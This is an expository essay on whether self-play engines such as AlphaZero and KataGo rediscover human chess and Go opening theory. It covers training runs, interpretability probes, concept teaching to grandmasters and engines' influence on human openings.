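# Do superhuman game engines converge on human strategy or depart from it?

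## Opening theory, game engines and three kinds of convergence

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. People have studied both for centuries, and computer programs, called engines, now play both better than any human. Some engines use knowledge that people wrote into them. Others learn by self-play, starting with random moves and improving only through games against themselves. A self-play engine never encounters a human game, so it cannot have copied human masters when its choices match theirs. Human and engine choices are easiest to compare in the opening, the first phase of a game, because the same positions recur there thousands of times and people have written down their assessments of them.

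### The two games

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no reply can stop. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Players write a move as a piece letter followed by the square where the piece lands. The letters a to h name the columns from White's left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a pawn move has no letter. In 1. e4, White opens by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares. In 3...Nf6, the dots show that Black is the one moving a knight to f6 on the third turn. The moves 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 make up the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings.

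Material is the total value of the pieces a side still has. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A gambit offers material, usually a pawn, in return for something harder to count, such as faster development of the other pieces.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives komi, a bonus for moving second that is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. A weaker player may start with handicap stones already on the board.

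Go players name corner points by counting lines from the two nearest edges. The 3-3 point lies on the third line from both, and the 4-4 point on the fourth. A stone on 3-3 secures the corner at once. A stone on 4-4 has more influence toward the sides and centre, but leaves the opponent room to invade the corner, typically at 3-3. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that players consider even, often giving one side territory and the other outside influence.

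### How opening theory forms

Opening theory is the accumulated human judgement about which first moves and replies are good. Players try a move in serious games, analysts publish their assessments of it, and students memorise the conclusions. The Spaniard Luis Ramírez de Lucena analysed eleven openings in a book from about 1497, the earliest printed chess theory with a fairly certain date. From 1966 the Yugoslav series *Chess Informant* annotated games in symbols instead of words so that players in any country could read the analysis.

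A move's popularity depends on more than its strength. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) used a database of 3.45 million games to model how the popularity of moves changes from year to year. Players respond to how often a move wins, how common it is and who plays it. In one line of the Caro–Kann Defence, a pawn exchange became less common as players kept losing with it. In other positions, a move did better when it was rare, perhaps because fewer opponents had prepared for it.

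The Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6 against the Ruy Lopez, shows how slowly such judgements can shift. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), theorists long considered it slightly worse for Black than the traditional 3...a6. It became fashionable after Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote that paper, used it to win the World Championship in 2000.

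Go openings have a similar history, but politics played a larger part. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traces them through 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. In seventeenth-century China, a rule fixed the first four stones on the 4-4 points, but Japan had abandoned that rule. Japanese opening theory developed in schools with hereditary titles, and later in newspapers, books and professional tournaments. A player's prestige could outweigh results. For example, one White reply became popular around 1990 and had a respectable win rate, but it vanished from professional play soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, judged it poor in 1996.

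After allowing for the symmetry of the board, Beheim counted 256 different pairs of first moves in the whole record, and the eight most common pairs cover 90% of the games. Those eight may be common simply because they are good, or because each generation learned them from the one before, in which case a different history would have left a different eight. Human records alone can hardly settle this, because they cover only one history. Beheim therefore treats engines trained without human games as a kind of natural experiment.

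### How engines search and learn

The 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that won that year's computer championship, illustrates the older way of building one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe its workings. People chose a list of features: material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and many others. Each feature has a weight, which developers tuned partly by hand and partly by automatic methods, and the engine scores a position by the weighted sum

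v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … ,

where φ₁ measures the first feature and w₁ is its weight. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first plays out any pending captures and checks.

Around this evaluation runs a search. The engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions at the end of each line, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. A shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that cannot affect the choice. The 2016 Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second. If it values a rook much as a human textbook does, that is poor evidence of convergence, because people supplied the features and much of the tuning. (Today's Stockfish no longer works this way.)

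AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, have no hand-written evaluation. In its place stands a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. The network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then decides which lines to examine. It grows a tree of future positions one playout at a time, and at each branching point it follows the move with the highest value of

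V + k · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here V is the average estimated result of the earlier playouts through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of those playouts, N_total is the number of playouts through all the moves from the same position, and k is a constant. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) sets k to 1.1.

Suppose, for example, that a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has V = 0.55, P = 0.6 and 80 playouts, for a total of 0.63. Move B has a lower average, V = 0.50, and only P = 0.1, but it has had just 4 playouts, so its total is 0.72 and it gets the next playout. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after four more playouts the search prefers A again. A move that the network rates poorly therefore still gets a few playouts, and it gets more if the results are good.

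Training uses this search as a teacher. The network starts with random numbers and so has no opinion about good play. It plays both sides of a game, with a search before every move, and stores for each position the share of playouts that each move received (π) and the eventual result (z, which in AlphaZero is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). An optimizer then adjusts the network's numbers θ to reduce

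(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p toward the choices of the search, which are usually better than the network's first guesses. The third keeps the network's weights from growing too large. None of the terms refers to how people play. As the network improves, it guides a better search, which produces better games to train on, and this cycle repeats over millions of games. To keep the program from settling too early on a few favourite moves, the designers add random noise to the move probabilities during self-play.

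Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the AlphaGo of 2016 learned from human games. It beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and much of the public story of computer Go is about it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that its move-choosing network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say it trained on thousands of amateur and professional games. AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, also used human data. Any human joseki these two engines play may therefore come from that data rather than from independent discovery.

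KataGo, Wu's Go engine, also starts from random play and uses no existing games. But Wu gave it some input features specific to Go and had it learn to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, which sped up training. These additions encode the rules and scoring of Go, not opinions about openings, so it still seems fair to count KataGo as independent of human theory. Both designs remain in use. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), for example, takes AlphaZero as its framework and KataGo as its closest practical precedent.

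### Rediscovery, agreement between runs and adoption

People who say that engines "converge" with human play can mean three different things.

Rediscovery happens when an engine trained without human games arrives at a strategy that people already used. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero came to play each of the twelve most popular human chess openings frequently during self-play. The frequency matters because a program that moves at random will eventually play any short sequence, so an opening counts as rediscovered only if the engine keeps playing it once it has become strong.

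Agreement between runs means that separately trained engines make the same choices. A run is one complete training of a network from its own random starting point, or seed. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs of AlphaZero and found that two preferred the Berlin Defence against the Ruy Lopez, while the other two preferred 3...a6.

In adoption, people change their play because they have studied an engine. Lappo and colleagues cite small pawn moves at the side of the board, such as h3, which strong engines introduced and which top players adopted before many others did.

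Only rediscovery and agreement between runs are evidence of independent convergence. Adoption would make human and engine play look alike even if the engine's move were one of ten equally good ones, because the players would be copying the engine. The 2016 version of AlphaGo has the reverse problem, since it was first trained on human games. Human games from before strong engines can therefore be compared with a self-play engine's games with some confidence, but a professional game from 2024 probably reflects some engine advice.

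Both independent kinds of convergence have weaknesses. Separate runs of AlphaZero share a network design, a search method and training settings, which may partly explain their agreement. Rediscovery compares two much less similar sources, a neural network and a human culture, but there is only one human record to compare with, and its players had been copying one another for centuries. The two kinds complement each other, because if separate runs disagree about a move, a match between one of them and human theory could be luck.

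### Strategies, conventions and norms

What the engine and people agree about also matters. A strategy, in the ordinary sense, works because of the rules and the situation. Go players generally take the corners before the sides and the centre because the edges of the board already enclose a corner on two sides. This would work even against an opponent who had never heard of the principle.

A convention is useful because others expect it, even though another way would have worked as well. In chess notation, for example, the columns could have run from h to a, but a player who wrote them that way today would confuse readers. A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group hold one another to. Lappo and colleagues note that in the Romantic chess of the eighteenth century, opponents could regard a player who declined a gambit as ungentlemanly. Accepting was therefore partly a matter of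 manners, regardless of its effect on the position. Self-play training rewards an engine only for the result, so the engine has no such reason to accept a gambit.

The boundaries are not always clear. Some human opening moves are objectively weak but work well against an opponent who does not know the single good answer. These moves are strategies for playing against people, and they are much less useful to an engine that trains against itself. If an engine drops such a move, that does not show that people were wrong to play it against each other.

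This question matters to people who reason about advanced AI because some of their arguments predict where capable optimizers will end up. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would adopt many of the same instrumental strategies, such as gaining resources, because these help to reach almost any goal. A more hopeful argument is that capable systems will arrive at norms like those of humans, such as keeping promises. Self-play engines are among the few systems that both exceed human ability and learned without human examples, so researchers can use them to check such predictions against a long human record. McGrath and colleagues had another reason to look for convergence, which was that people will struggle to understand a strong network's decisions if its internal workings bear no resemblance to human concepts. The check is narrow, however, because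 chess engines all have the same goal of winning the game and have no way to make promises.

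## What AlphaZero learned about chess without human games

In 2017, AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours, and the fully trained engine played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game. To study the kind of chess it had learned, Silver and colleagues selected the twelve openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games.

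### The twelve popular openings

For each of the twelve openings, the researchers plotted the share of self-play games that contained it at each point in training. AlphaZero played all twelve frequently. It also played a 100-game match against Stockfish from each starting position, and won the matches convincingly.

Chance can't explain the frequencies. The Ruy Lopez takes five moves to reach, three by White and two by Black. A program choosing legal moves at random would play exactly that sequence about once in nine million games, or about five times in all of AlphaZero's training.

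The test is lenient, though, because popular openings are short and together cover most of the natural ways to bring out the pieces. Any engine that played sensibly would have trouble avoiding them. The test also covered only openings that are popular with people. To find where AlphaZero departed from people, the researchers would also have needed to look for openings that it played often and people rarely play. The match results don't help much here, because AlphaZero was the stronger engine and could win from either side of the same opening.

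An opening's curve in the plots can also fall without AlphaZero having found anything wrong with the opening, because an opening depends on both players' moves. The Sicilian Defence, for example, begins 1. e4 c5. If the network switches to 1. d4 as White, the Sicilian disappears from its games, even if 1...c5 is still its preferred reply to 1. e4.

Silver and colleagues published ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. AlphaZero played White in eight of them, opening with 1. d4 six times and 1. Nf3 twice. As Black in the other two, it answered Stockfish's Ruy Lopez with the Berlin Defence. The researchers chose these games as examples, so the sample doesn't show how often AlphaZero played each opening.

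### How many first moves are worth playing

McGrath and colleagues made a fuller comparison that includes every legal first move. They trained AlphaZero from scratch several times, for a million steps each, and recorded the network's move probabilities without search. They took the human games from the ChessBase archive. According to the first version of their paper, the archive has only 135 games from 1400 to 1800, the earliest from Valencia in 1475. For the twentieth century they took roughly 10,000 games per decade, and from 1970 on they used games by the highest-rated players.

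They measured the variety of first moves by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of games (or the network's probability) for move i, and the unit is the bit. If every game starts with the same move, H is 0. Two equally common moves give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and each further doubling adds another bit. The figure is easier to picture as an effective number of moves, 2 to the power H, which is how many equally common moves would give the same entropy.

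| First moves | Entropy in bits | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after training, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

An entropy of 0.33 bits would result if 94% of games began with 1. e4 and the rest with a single alternative. Over the following centuries 1. d4, and later 1. c4 and 1. Nf3, took a larger share. Human players thus widened their range of first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with all twenty and dropped most of them.

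Part of the contrast comes from the starting points. An untrained network gives every move about the same probability, which is the highest entropy possible, so AlphaZero's figure could only fall. The human figure began near zero and had little room to fall. McGrath and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They point out that the human archive mostly holds games by fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its play as a beginner. The human figure also pools thousands of players, while AlphaZero's describes a single network. Even if each grandmaster always played the same first move, the pooled entropy could still be high because different grandmasters could favour different moves.

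The final levels are even harder to compare, because noise inflates AlphaZero's. Random noise had a weight of one quarter in self-play, and the network learned from the searches it disturbed. Suppose an engine rated four first moves equally good and all others useless. Its entropy should be 2 bits. If a quarter of its choices came from a random draw over all twenty moves, the entropy would rise to 3.1 bits, or almost nine effective moves. The search discards many of the bad moves that the noise suggests, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, it could account for much of the gap between 3.7 and 7 effective moves, so these figures don't establish that AlphaZero rates twice as many first moves playable as grandmasters do. McGrath and colleagues give a similar warning about the networks' marked preference for 1. d4 late in training, because the training games were quick and deliberately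 noisy.

Black's replies to 1. e4 are better evidence of rediscovery than the list of twelve openings, because they include unpopular moves and can be measured against a baseline. Human players mostly choose one of four replies: 1...e5, 1...c5 (the Sicilian), 1...e6 (the French Defence) or 1...c6 (the Caro–Kann). These are four of the twenty legal replies, so the untrained network gave them 20% of its probability. By about 60,000 training steps, their share had grown to 80%.

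For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's opening moves stayed close to random. Then 1. e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, only 1% of the training. After 1. e4 e5, the network's preference for both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 rose at first, but it soon dropped 2. d4 in favour of 2. Nf3, which is also the normal human choice.

### Four training runs and the Ruy Lopez

Agreement on a few good moves still leaves the choice among them. The Berlin result mentioned earlier is informative here because McGrath and colleagues repeated the whole training four times. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, the finished networks gave these probabilities to Black's replies:

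| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Black has thirty legal replies in this position. In every run, the network assigned between 93% and 95% of the probability to the Berlin and 3...a6 combined. Modern theory also considers these the two best replies, and many players today think they are equally good. The four networks differ sharply, however, in which of the two they favor.

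The search formula given earlier suggests how a network can come to put 90% on one of two moves that are equal or nearly equal in strength. If two moves have the same average result, the search divides its playouts between them roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gives them. Training then pulls the network toward that same division, so nothing pushes it back to fifty-fifty. Any small difference in the estimated results, even an accidental one, shifts the probabilities, and the next round of training starts from the shifted probabilities. The network also trains more on the line it favors and may come to play it better.

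McGrath and colleagues conclude that the split supports the human view that neither reply gives a definite advantage. That seems right, though four runs are too few to show how often training would lead to each move. A single run can also be misleading. Someone who saw only Run 2 might have concluded that AlphaZero favors the Berlin, and someone who saw only Run 1 that it favors the traditional 3...a6.

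Human players also went through a period of strongly preferring 3...a6, but theirs lasted much longer, until Kramnik made the Berlin fashionable. One AlphaZero run adopted the Berlin after roughly 100,000 steps, a tenth of its training. But two of the four runs settled on 3...a6, as older human theory had, so it would be unfair to say that AlphaZero saw at once what people had missed. The runs do show that the human preference for 3...a6 could persist without the move being much better. Players who never test an alternative don't develop good ways of playing it, so it continues to look inferior.

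### Human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues also examined the network's internal computation, not just its moves. They used linear probes to test whether it had developed anything like the ideas people use to explain chess, such as king safety or a threat to the queen.

The AlphaZero network processes a position in twenty successive blocks, and each block puts out 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a concept from these numbers:

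g = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where z₁ is the first activation, w₁ its weight, and b a constant. The researchers took about 100,000 positions from human games, computed the true value of the concept in each, and fitted the weights. They penalised large weights so that the probe would rely on few activations. (For yes-or-no concepts they passed the sum through a function that turns it into a probability.) Then they tested the probe on 30,000 positions that it had not seen. A weighted sum can do very little work of its own, so if it predicts the concept well, the network must already have done most of the computation.

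For concepts with a numerical value, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The researchers calculated it for each block at many stages of training. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board position and to an untrained network. If a concept scores high in the trained network but low in both controls, training has made it readable.

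Some of the concepts were parts of the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and passed pawns. Many were easy to predict from the trained network's activations. AlphaZero was never trained on Stockfish's evaluation, but after 64,000 training steps, a weighted sum of the activations in any block from the tenth on could recover much of Stockfish's overall score for a position (r² above 0.75).

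McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and got very similar results. Separately trained networks are therefore much more alike in these concepts than in how they play the Ruy Lopez. This makes sense if the concepts are useful in nearly every game, while the choice between two equally good replies doesn't affect the result.

The match with human concepts was incomplete. Several concepts about pawns scored poorly throughout, possibly because the probe could use only a few activations, which makes it poorly suited to detecting features spread over many squares. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's assessment of material became harder to predict from the later blocks. This fits an earlier observation, by people who had studied AlphaZero's games, that AlphaZero values unequal exchanges of pieces differently from Stockfish 8.

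Comparing only the evaluations of AlphaZero and Stockfish will show a difference even if the engines would choose the same move, because they divide the work differently between evaluation and search. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, there were twelve where it rated White higher than Stockfish did. In all twelve, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search plays out pending captures before it scores a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead a little by itself.

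Probing can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, so a list of human concepts would miss any knowledge AlphaZero has that has no human counterpart. McGrath and colleagues tried to get around this by breaking the activations into recurring patterns without using labels. Some of the patterns were recognisable, such as the squares that the opponent's pieces could reach, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained. The probes also detected most of their target concepts in the first ten blocks, so they reveal much less about what happens afterwards.

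A probe may also detect a concept that plays no part in the network's decisions. The probe detects a correlation, and the network could be computing something else that usually accompanies the concept. One could test this by changing the concept and seeing whether the move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change independently. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, taking the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Finally, the test positions all came from human games, and human concepts may describe AlphaZero less well in positions that only AlphaZero reaches.

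### Piece values, with and without the usual rules

To get closer to what the network uses, McGrath and colleagues turned the procedure around and tried to predict its estimate of the result from human concepts. They began with the simplest ones, the differences in the number of each kind of piece:

v̂ = tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b).

Here d_P is the number of pawns the side to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other terms are the same difference for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Tanh maps the sum into the range from −1 to 1, because the network's estimate lies in that range. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns.

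Early in training, AlphaZero's piece values made no sense. After about 128,000 steps they had settled close to textbook values, and three separate runs gave similar results. The rules contain no piece values and nobody had supplied any, so AlphaZero rediscovered them in the strict sense. The hand-tuned Stockfish could not provide this kind of evidence.

The values are averages, however. AlphaZero doesn't add up the values of its pieces, and in some positions it may give up a rook for a bishop. Human players also treat the textbook values as a first guess, which they adjust to the position.

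If piece values reflect what the pieces can do under the rules of chess, then different rules should give different values. Tomašev, Paquet, Hassabis and Kramnik tested this in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). They trained AlphaZero on variants of chess with small rule changes that Kramnik had proposed, and estimated piece values in a similar way. In variants where the pawns were more mobile, such as one where a pawn may advance two squares from anywhere, not just its starting square, the other pieces were worth fewer pawns than in ordinary chess. The human values thus depend on the rules of ordinary chess, and people and AlphaZero arrived at the same values because they were playing by the same rules.

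### The order in which AlphaZero learned

To find when each concept began to matter, McGrath and colleagues ran the same kind of regression with six broader Stockfish scores in place of the piece counts: material, space (safe squares behind one's own front line), mobility, king safety, threats and imbalance (a comparison of each side's mix of pieces). Material and space were the first to measurably affect AlphaZero's estimates, after 2,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats followed after 8,000 steps and became important only at around 32,000, while imbalance never contributed much.

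The sudden improvement in the opening fits this timetable. AlphaZero learned most of what it knows about material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and the familiar openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. A player who doesn't yet know that losing a knight is bad gains little from choosing 1. e4 over 1. f3, because blunders decide the game before the choice of opening can affect the result.

Kramnik checked the sequence by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in one training run, with 100 games for each pairing. He described the differences before he had seen the measurements. The version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all its games against the version at 32,000, which evaluated material soundly. The version at 64,000 steps handled king safety better and could give up material for an attack. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could predict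 which of these attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted the sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

The same games gave Kramnik the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play (slow manoeuvring for lasting advantages). The researchers tested this by having successive versions play 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, the engine gained 152 Elo points, the usual unit of playing strength, in the sharp openings and 123 in the quiet ones. The larger gain in sharp openings fits Kramnik's impression, but the difference is small, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

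Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first, and most learn to spot a threat to a piece before they learn to plan. This parallel may not mean much, because material predicts the winner better than any other simple feature, so almost any learner that improves by predicting results will find it early. The history of human openings doesn't resemble AlphaZero's training at all, as the first-move figures show. If there is a natural order for learning chess, it seems to apply to the basic concepts and much less to openings.

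### Teaching AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas to grandmasters

These findings concern knowledge that people already had. To learn what else AlphaZero knew, chess players long relied on studying its games and noticing patterns, such as often advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. But people tend to notice what human chess already has words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for unfamiliar ideas in the network itself and then tried to teach them to people.

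They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, that is, a list of weights v like the ones in a probe. This time no human label told them what the weights should predict. They used AlphaZero's own choices instead. In each position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for the weights that score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

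minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, keeps the concept simple. For plans whose point is to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. To avoid elementary ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

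The procedure yields many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered twice. First they required that a concept be teachable to another network. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next they tested whether each concept was closer to AlphaZero's play than to human play. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through the network, and kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those in the grandmaster games. About a quarter of the remaining concepts failed this test.

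A concept that passed the filter was new only in the sense that it fit AlphaZero's games better than it fit a sample of grandmaster games, based on how AlphaZero's own network represents both. A grandmaster may still have had the idea before, and the researchers note that an advanced concept will nearly always be related to known ones.

Four grandmasters then took part in the teaching experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but with no explanation in words and no hint about which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles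 for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four improved. One went from 0 correct answers out of 12 to 5, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth, who had 16 puzzles in the first round, went from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of about as many after it. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

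Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and they fell on two of the thirteen concepts and stayed the same on three. That much spread implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so the improvement is probably not just luck.

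It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied randomly chosen AlphaZero moves, so the players may simply have got used to looking for strange moves. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because players at this level search for unusual ideas all the time. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between the rounds. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

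One of the puzzles shows what was unfamiliar. The grandmaster wanted to develop the bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. Provoking a pawn move this way is an old trick, but the reason for it surprised the player. With Black's pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop (9 points for 6 by the beginner's count) and go on developing, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn isn't there. The grandmaster called the bishop move clever, and after studying this concept solved two of the four new puzzles, having solved none before.

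The grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved giving up a pawn for space. In one of the later puzzles, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, an advance on the edge of the board, but rejected it because Black could use a rook to keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero's line allows the same reply, but the engine evaluates the rook as badly placed.

In both cases, AlphaZero used ideas that grandmasters know (provoking a weakness, gaining space, sacrificing material) in situations where they have learned to do something else. Schut and colleagues think human rules of thumb partly explain this difference. Players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules influence which plans they consider. AlphaZero never learned these as explicit rules, so it may depart from them more readily when its calculations go against them.

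Some of the difference, though, comes from the players' circumstances and would remain even if humans and AlphaZero knew the same things about chess. A grandmaster with a winning position usually simplifies it, because hours of play are tiring and every complication is a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward winning quickly, so it may choose a slow plan that a person would find exhausting. In a level position, people may also choose a slightly worse move to complicate the game. Like an opening trap, this works against a fallible opponent but is much less useful in self-play.

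## How engines changed the openings that chess players choose

DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public, so very few players could use it to study openings. They learned from engines that ran on their own computers. From the 1990s these were hand-written engines such as Fritz and later Stockfish, and engines with neural networks followed after 2017. Any resemblance between players and engines in these decades therefore comes mostly from players adopting engine ideas. Comparing the two still shows which of those ideas players found useful and where strong players prefer something else.

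### Human and computer opening books

By the early 2000s, serious players prepared with both a database of past games and an engine. The database showed what others had tried, and the engine caught tactical mistakes. Engine advice on slow plans was less convincing. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, note that people sometimes doubted engine evaluations of closed positions even when engines were far stronger than any human.

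In *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* (2006), Levene and Bar-Ilan tested how closely the openings in about a million human games matched those in 277,000 games that some 2,000 engines had played against each other since 2000. For the starting position and 25 positions from late in the opening, they listed the moves played in each collection and calculated three similarity scores, each of which equals 1 for a perfect match.

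The simplest score is overlap, the number of moves that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.61. The second compares the moves' popularity rankings:

M = 1 − (1/M_max) · Σ |1/r_human − 1/r_engine|,

where r_human and r_engine are a move's ranks in the two lists and M_max is the largest value the sum could take. The reciprocals make a disagreement about the first choice count far more than one about the tenth. M averaged 0.77. The third score compares how often each move occurred, and it averaged 0.70. People and engines thus mostly shared their favourite moves and differed on the rarer ones.

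People and engines chose first moves in very similar proportions. Both opened with 1. e4 in 44.4% of games. People played 1. d4 in 36% of games and engines in 38%, and the same five moves ranked in the same order for both.

Engines of that period took their openings from a book, a stored set of positions with recommended moves, which programmers usually built from human games. For Deep Blue's 1997 match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin refined a book of about 4,000 positions. The program extended it with statistics on which moves people had played, how recently and with what results. As Levene and Bar-Ilan point out, such statistics often reflect fashion. If engines and people favour the same move because programmers copied it from human games, their agreement is not evidence that the move is strong.

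A more independent comparison would need an opening book that an engine worked out for itself. Programmers used deep searches to build such books for Awari, a board game without a large archive of human games. Chess programmers had little reason to do so because human theory was available and worked. In 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz 3 after making a crucial mistake just as it left its opening book.

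### Three changes in opening play

After DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017, Carlsen's team kept preparing with Stockfish because it had nothing better, as the team's head, Peter Heine Nielsen, recalls in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, started in 2018. In January 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published *Game Changer*, a book about a much larger set of AlphaZero's games. Stockfish gained a neural network in September 2020 with Stockfish 12, which was free, ran on an ordinary laptop, and was about 130 Elo points stronger than the previous version.

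Engines made the Berlin and Petroff Defences respectable again, according to *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026* (Olson, 2026), a study of 1.2 million master games. In the main line of the Berlin, the queens come off by move eight and Black's king can no longer castle, which older theory counted against Black. The Petroff (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6) was considered solid but passive. Black's reply 1...e5, which leads to both defences, had fallen to about a fifth of all 1. e4 games in the 1990s but is back to almost 40% in the 2020s.

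AlphaZero's games had given it a reputation for sacrificing material to attack, which the Berlin hardly fits. Nielsen could see no reason for the engine's preference except that the Berlin is a good defence, perhaps the best (though, as described earlier, only two of four training runs favoured it). Engines don't fully explain the revival. Kramnik's earlier success with the Berlin must have persuaded many players. Olson's figures also cover every opening that starts 1. e4 e5, not just the Berlin.

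Neural engines had more influence on the early advance of the rook's pawn. A white pawn that gets from h2 to h6 takes squares away from a king castled on that side, and it can stay there for the rest of the game. Traditional teaching discourages the advance because it develops no piece. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, says the idea is old, but that neural engines rate it much higher than hand-written ones did. The benefit often comes too late for a move-by-move search to find it.

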